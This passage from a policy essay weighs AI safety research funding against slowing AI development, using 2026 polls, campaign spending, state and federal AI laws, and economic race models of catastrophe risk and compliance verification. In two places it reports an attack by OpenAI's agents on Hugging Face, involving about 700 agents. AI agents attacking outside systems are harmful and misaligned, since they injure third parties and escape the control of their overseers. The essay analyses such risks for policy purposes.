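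The comparison is a bit unfair because much of the $725 billion pays for serving customers rather than building stronger models, and the table leaves out safety research inside companies, which may be the largest item. If 5 percent of the capital spending, the share Gan assumes for compute, supported safety, that would be about $36 billion, but nobody has measured the real share.

Funding is probably acceptable partly because it constrains nobody. A grant to a university laboratory doesn't stop any company from training its next model, and OpenAI's subsidies bring it users. But a policy that nobody opposes can also lack active supporters. IFP's budget for the US testing center is still a proposal.

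Funding also stays uncontroversial only while it is small or somebody else pays. The AI Futures Project's idea of raising the share of compute that companies must spend on safety research from 5 to 25 percent would take a fifth of a company's chips away from other uses. A company might fight that as hard as a limit on how fast it develops AI.

### What Americans told pollsters

Americans support slowing AI, at least as pollsters describe it. In a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The US lead is a matter of months, so the country may not be able to do both.

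The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same week had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called this very important, but they said the same about promoting innovation. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* summarize larger surveys that followed in October. The table paraphrases the questions, as the news reports mostly did.

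| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended September 20 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Same poll | 1,277 adults | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |
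| Reuters/Ipsos, ended October 5 | 3,526 registered voters | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans do |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 adults | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | about 67% not enough, 22% about right |

The second question is the least informative, because it is hard to say no to developing something "safely and responsibly". About a third of people were unsure about the first question or didn't answer it. None of the questions mentioned the downsides of a slowdown, such as later medical treatments or lower share prices, so support might shrink once opponents started pointing them out.

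The reported results also don't cover funding for safety research. They show that slowing AI is more popular than unpopular, but not whether voters would prefer it to a larger safety budget. In the October ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party on AI, while 26 percent trusted Democrats more and 19 percent trusted Republicans more.

### Campaign money and the November elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

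By Olson's argument, the opponents of regulation should have spent far more, but they didn't. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The tracker Stan cites counts only $79 million for the AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. Even so, Public First alone spent about as much as Open Philanthropy's offer and the Alignment Project combined. The sides were so even partly because an AI company paid for much of the pro-regulation side, and few causes whose benefits are spread widely have a sponsor like that.

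Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The difference means little, since Leading the Future gave a lot of its money to candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

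The victory also hurt the industry in other ways. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after many of the company's employees objected. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. In the last weeks before the November 3 election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

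On election night voters also opposed AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, the most successful restrictions of the year. Wilson's scheme helps explain why. People who live next to a data center hear the noise and worry about their electricity bills, so the benefits of stopping one are concentrated too, and the neighbors know they would benefit. But these complaints have little to do with whether defenses will arrive before hazards, and a local ban slows AI only if the company can't build somewhere else.

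Democrats won a majority in both chambers, but voters had many reasons to choose them besides AI. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. The election's effect on politicians may matter more than voters' reasons. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of defying voters on AI than of the industry's money. Some candidates backed by that money have already disappointed the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

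### What governments adopted

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

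The same day, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, including independent audits of whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The Accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. It also sets no limit on speed, consistent with Trump's statement a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

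Gan applies the model of three racing companies to the Accord and concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because its auditors can't tell a company to wait and each company would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could lower the risk by making companies work harder on safety. But even if every company had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the companies coordinated their speed. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions.

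States have gone further than the federal government, though mostly in the same direction. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. Illinois passed an outright restriction in August 2025, barring companies from offering therapy conducted by AI. That law stops a few small firms from offering one use of AI and barely affects the frontier companies.

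The industry doesn't always win when it tries to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on its assumption that AI would be adopted faster. Trump has sided with the industry, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

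Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress on frontier models, in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve stronger state laws. Other members' proposals go much further, ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

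The new Congress will still find it hard to pass any of these. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Leading the Future can therefore lose many elections and still get most of what it wants. Democrats also disagree about how to organize their own work, and some incoming committee chairs oppose a special AI committee that would take over part of their jurisdiction.

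The measures with the best prospects impose their costs somewhere else. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. Congress may also tighten limits on chip exports before the new members arrive. Those limits mainly affect Chinese companies and Nvidia, which lost much of Washington's sympathy that autumn because of its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Wilson thought this sort of scandal could get a costly rule past an organized industry.

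### Are companies asking for limits to protect themselves?

When 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI, some opponents dismissed such efforts as profit-seeking, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They claim that large companies want rules that hold back smaller competitors, either by adding legal costs or by locking in the companies' current ranking.

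The charge also deserves to be taken seriously because an agreement among rivals to develop more slowly resembles an agreement to produce less, which competition law normally forbids to protect customers. Gan's common rule is the speed that serves the companies' joint interests, without counting customers' losses. In that model, companies would want a common rule for purely selfish reasons, even though the danger is real. So the danger can be real even if companies would profit from a limit, but the limit they choose may still be wrong.

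The industry's behavior only partly fits the charge. If limits were a dependable way to make money, most of the industry's political money should have gone to support them, but it was split fairly evenly. OpenAI was on both sides, since the company endorsed the letter and its president was among the biggest donors to Leading the Future. A scheme to protect the leading companies would presumably also have involved more of them. By one count, the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, and xAI was missing.

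The letter isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because the companies gave up nothing by asking for preparation. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that it was too soft and presented AI as a good thing in need of extra care. Companies that delay a model at their own expense, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn, give better evidence that they believe their own warnings.

Mixed motives are common in regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. The bootleggers' support is a reason to read the details carefully, though it doesn't prove that the law was bad. In AI, the details to watch include high fixed costs of compliance, limits on open-weight models that are cheap rather than dangerous,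 and clauses that cancel stricter state laws. The industry's lobbying is easiest to see in these last clauses, which would weaken regulation. A threshold as high as the FRONTIER Act's spares newcomers for now, though Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would cover dozens of models by the end of 2028.

### Accidents and share prices

The accidents of 2026 changed opinion inside the industry more than public opinion. In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman, long a leading advocate of going faster, said the attack on Hugging Face in July was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give themselves "enough time for society to harden around some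 of these new capability levels". He was making the argument for putting defenses first, even though his own company would have to wait for them. OpenAI's official statement was more cautious, describing a need to slow down "at some point in the future".

Mowshowitz also changed his position after the attack. He had opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought it was premature and the tools for doing it were poor. Afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models.

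In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36 percent in August 2026 to 39 percent in September. Most of the public was already worried, but the accidents probably made AI more prominent in the campaign, and they gave politicians and executives examples to point to.

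The stock market makes slowing AI politically harder. About 40 percent of the US market is now tied to expectations about AI, Axios reports, and a record one third of Americans' wealth is in shares. If a slowdown cut the price of AI-related shares by a tenth, the whole market would fall by about 4 percent, even if other shares held steady. Millions of savers would then lose money, as well as a few companies. Savers could see that loss on their statements, but they couldn't see a catastrophe that the slowdown had prevented. Trump regards the industry as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so falling share prices would probably harden his opposition to limits.

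As more AI companies list their shares, more people will have a stake in fast development. Listing also gives executives a new reason to avoid delays, because shareholders have paid for growth. The only test so far is Anthropic, whose share price rose when it announced its six-week training delay. Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that six weeks was too short to matter. A common rule that slowed every company for a year or two would be a much harder test of investors' tolerance for delay.

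## Does each approach make the other work better or worse?

Governments can fund safety research without confronting the companies and savers who would lose from a limit on the speed of AI development, so they may end up doing only the research. That would be fine if research could replace slowing down, but if each approach needs the other, research alone will achieve less than people would expect from the amount spent on it.

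### More safety research or a speed limit?

Gan makes the most direct comparison. If three competing companies each put 25 percent of their compute into safety, Gan puts the risk from their race at 53.6 percent, or 4.1 percent if a common rule also sets their speed.

Much of that difference comes from how long the speed limit lasts. With the usual 5 percent devoted to safety, the common rule produces a 69-month takeoff, which is too long for a country whose rival would need about a year to catch up. If the rule can add only 12 months, the risk is 47 percent, not much lower than with the extra safety research.

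Gan's paper on risk ceilings, which uses the same scenario, tests a rule that adds 12 months and also puts 25 percent of compute into safety. Together the two papers give the chance of a catastrophe in four cases:

| | 5 percent of compute in safety | 25 percent of compute in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule adds 12 months | 47% | 16% |

The extra safety research saves 21 points in a race and 31 under the rule. The extra year saves 28 points with the usual safety research and 37 with more of it. Each makes the other more effective because safety knowledge depends on how fast researchers learn multiplied by how long they have. Gan assumes that five times as much compute makes safety research about 1.6 times as fast. In 18 months, companies that give safety the larger share of compute therefore learn as much as they would in 29 months at the usual share.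 If they take 30 months and also use the larger share, they learn 49 months' worth instead of 30.

### Which assumptions matter

Whether each approach makes the other work better or worse depends mostly on the starting risk. Suppose every hazard were about a fifth as large, so that racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If companies responded in the same way, the four figures in the table would be roughly 25, 15, 12 and 4 percent. Extra safety research would then save about 10 points in a race and about 9 under the rule. Each approach would make the other slightly less effective, because it would leave less danger to remove. Someone who thinks the risk is low can reasonably treat the two as alternatives, while someone who thinks it is very high should want both.

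Gan also assumes a fixed amount of protection from each month of safety research. If each month provided twice as much, racing would carry a 44 percent risk and the unrestricted common rule 3.5 percent. If it provided three quarters as much, racing would carry an 89 percent risk. If safety research provided no protection, neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would choose to slow down, because waiting would only prolong the danger.

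The model stops counting danger when AI surpasses top human experts, on the assumption that people who still control such an AI can use it to align its successors. When Gan lets the danger continue afterwards, the comparison changes little. Extra safety research at full speed saves 33 points instead of 29, and combining it with a year's delay saves 64 instead of 59. The effect is much larger for rules that slow companies mainly at the end. Making researchers use old models saves 30 points instead of 7, because whatever they learn in the last months keeps protecting people later.

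### What companies do with the extra time

Gan compares the other rules with two kinds of 12-month pause, one that frees compute for safety research and one that frees it for customers, under several assumptions about safety research. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that companies follow each rule and don't otherwise change their speed, so more safety research at full speed does better here than in the race.

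| Assumption | More safety at full speed | Pause, compute to customers | Pause, compute to safety | More safety and a slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 29 | 12 | 55 | 59 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 7 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| Half of early knowledge works on the final models | 21 | 10 | 42 | 47 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 28 | 12 | 49 | 59 |

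In the main scenario, the pause is more than four times as useful when the compute goes to safety as when it all goes to customers. Researchers learn at 2.16 times the usual speed in the first case and at half the usual speed in the second, when they can still, for instance, study models already in use. About 4 of the 12 points would remain even if nobody learned anything, because the company catches up faster after the pause.

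IFP would define pacing as moving compute and staff out of the riskiest automated research and into either safety work or spreading existing AI more widely. Moving them into spreading existing AI would be easier to audit and has its own benefits, but by Gan's numbers it would do much less than safety work to prepare people for stronger models.

### When better safety tempts companies to speed up

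People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In Gan's model of the race, companies that have to put 25 percent of their compute into safety raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If they had kept it at 50, the risk would have fallen to 46 percent instead of 54, so the faster race cancels a little over a quarter of the benefit. Companies speed up because safety research has removed some of the danger that waiting would have reduced, while each company still gains as much from arriving early.

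Real companies would probably speed up less than the model predicts, because they need revenue from customers. Companies in the model earn none during the takeoff period, so they lose nothing by taking all of the customers' compute. Gan gets a similar result by a different route, though. When safety research becomes 1.25 to 2 times as productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

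Evidence from cars is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts saved lives, and they found little sign of riskier driving. But drivers suffer much of the harm from their own crashes, while each company in Gan's race counts only a third of the danger it adds. That gives companies more reason than drivers have to trade safety for speed.

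A speed limit prevents most of this. Under Gan's common rule, companies also speed up when safety research becomes a quarter more productive, but only from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of compute. The risk still falls, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would also lead companies to choose the same pace as under the common rule, because no company could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. The AI Futures Project's publication rule covers safety research, so it would keep companies level only on the capability findings that came out of that work.

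### Does faster safety progress make restraint easier?

Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about their two companies, which can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. In the earlier example, where safety advanced at half a company's full speed, pacing became possible at a danger of 0.5 and racing impossible above 1. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, those boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Two companies facing a danger of 0.3 could then settle into pacing, which they couldn't do when safety advanced more slowly.

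Faster safety progress has two opposite effects on companies' incentive to race. It encourages racing by making it less dangerous, since capability doesn't get as far ahead of safety. But it also encourages pacing, because each company gives up only a fifth of its speed instead of half. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, the second effect is at least as strong as the first.

Companies may still race, however fast safety progresses. Suppose the danger is zero at the safety threshold and rises steadily beyond it. If it rises slowly enough, two companies can settle into racing because each expects the other to race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. If they can hide new models for a while, both may end up racing at any level of danger.

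Companies in Gan's model also go faster when safety improves, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's, but they can go faster than safety allows. Fudenberg and Koh's companies stay within that limit because each can punish a rival that pulls ahead, which Gan's companies cannot do. This hopeful result therefore depends on companies being able to see what their rivals are doing.

### Verification as a technology to speed up

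Tools for checking compliance are a protective technology that makes slowing possible. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the industry to run a consortium to develop them. The consortium would create shared hardware for testing the tools, hold prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate the building of a data center that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants defense and science agencies to fund the research, and intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation.

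Better safety research makes the inspectors' job easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a danger of 0.9, their formula implies that a company gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for more than 0.61 of the model's units of time. If safety progress rose from 50 to 54 percent of full speed, it would have to stay hidden for more than 1.22 units. At 55 percent, companies would never gain from cheating. The effect is large because 0.9 is close to the danger at which companies would pace even without inspectors. At a danger of 0.6, the same improvement increases the time cheating must stay hidden only from 0.09 units to 0.14.

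### Does visible safety work weaken support for limits?

Safety funding could make limits on AI development less popular, because a government that has funded a testing center or signed the White House Accord can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem. Gan notes that even if Congress wrote the Accord's audits into law, each company would still choose how fast to develop AI.

But safety research also produces evidence that people use to argue for limits. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR found that about 700 of them had taken part, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. Funding for safety work helps train people who understand the risks and may later ask for restrictions, as many employees of AI companies did in July. IFP adds that if governments aren't prepared when serious harm occurs, the public may demand crude measures such as a ban on data centers. So safety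 work could lead to better limits, even if it delayed them.

Climate policy is a partial parallel. Some people fear that research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere will weaken support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this on people in Germany. Those who learned about the technique bought more carbon offsets than those who didn't, apparently because they found it threatening. Legislators with a budget to balance may behave differently from individuals.

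### How should a funder divide the money?

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between safety research and verification tools. Let *s* be the share for safety and *v* the share for verification, so that *s* + *v* = 1. Let *w* be the chance that governments would adopt a one-year common slowdown if they could check it. Using the four cases from Gan's papers, the expected fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, is:

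21.4√s + w√v × (28 + 9.2√s)

Spending everything on safety saves 21.4 points in a race. A slowdown alone saves 28, and having both saves another 9.2. The chance that verification tools are ready in time is √v, where v is the share of the money spent on them. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so a quarter of the money produces half of the effect. Apart from Gan's figures, these assumptions are invented.

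| Chance that governments would adopt a slowdown they could check | Best share for verification | Risk with the best split | Risk with everything on safety | Risk with everything on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 53% | 54% | 72% |
| 25% | 14% | 52% | 54% | 68% |
| 50% | 35% | 47% | 54% | 61% |
| 75% | 49% | 42% | 54% | 54% |
| 100% | 59% | 35% | 54% | 47% |

Verification deserves little money if coordination is very unlikely, but safety research deserves a large share even if coordination is certain. A funder loses little by favoring safety research when the chance of coordination is below about one in four. Above that, the loss from ignoring verification becomes large.

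No foundation could buy effects this large with $100 million, but the best split doesn't depend much on their size. If the money bought only a tenth of each effect, a funder who put the odds at 50 percent should still give verification 31 percent. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, verification's share would be about 25 percent.

Other people's funding matters more. AI companies already pay for some safety research, partly because it makes their products better, while few customers would pay for a tool that lets a foreign inspector count chips. This is a reason to give verification more than the table suggests, unless governments take up IFP's proposals and pay for it themselves. Timing also matters, because an accident could make governments want a slowdown within weeks, but engineers may need years to build reliable tools. The funder should therefore base its decision on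 the odds of coordination it expects by the time the tools are ready, which could be much higher than today's.
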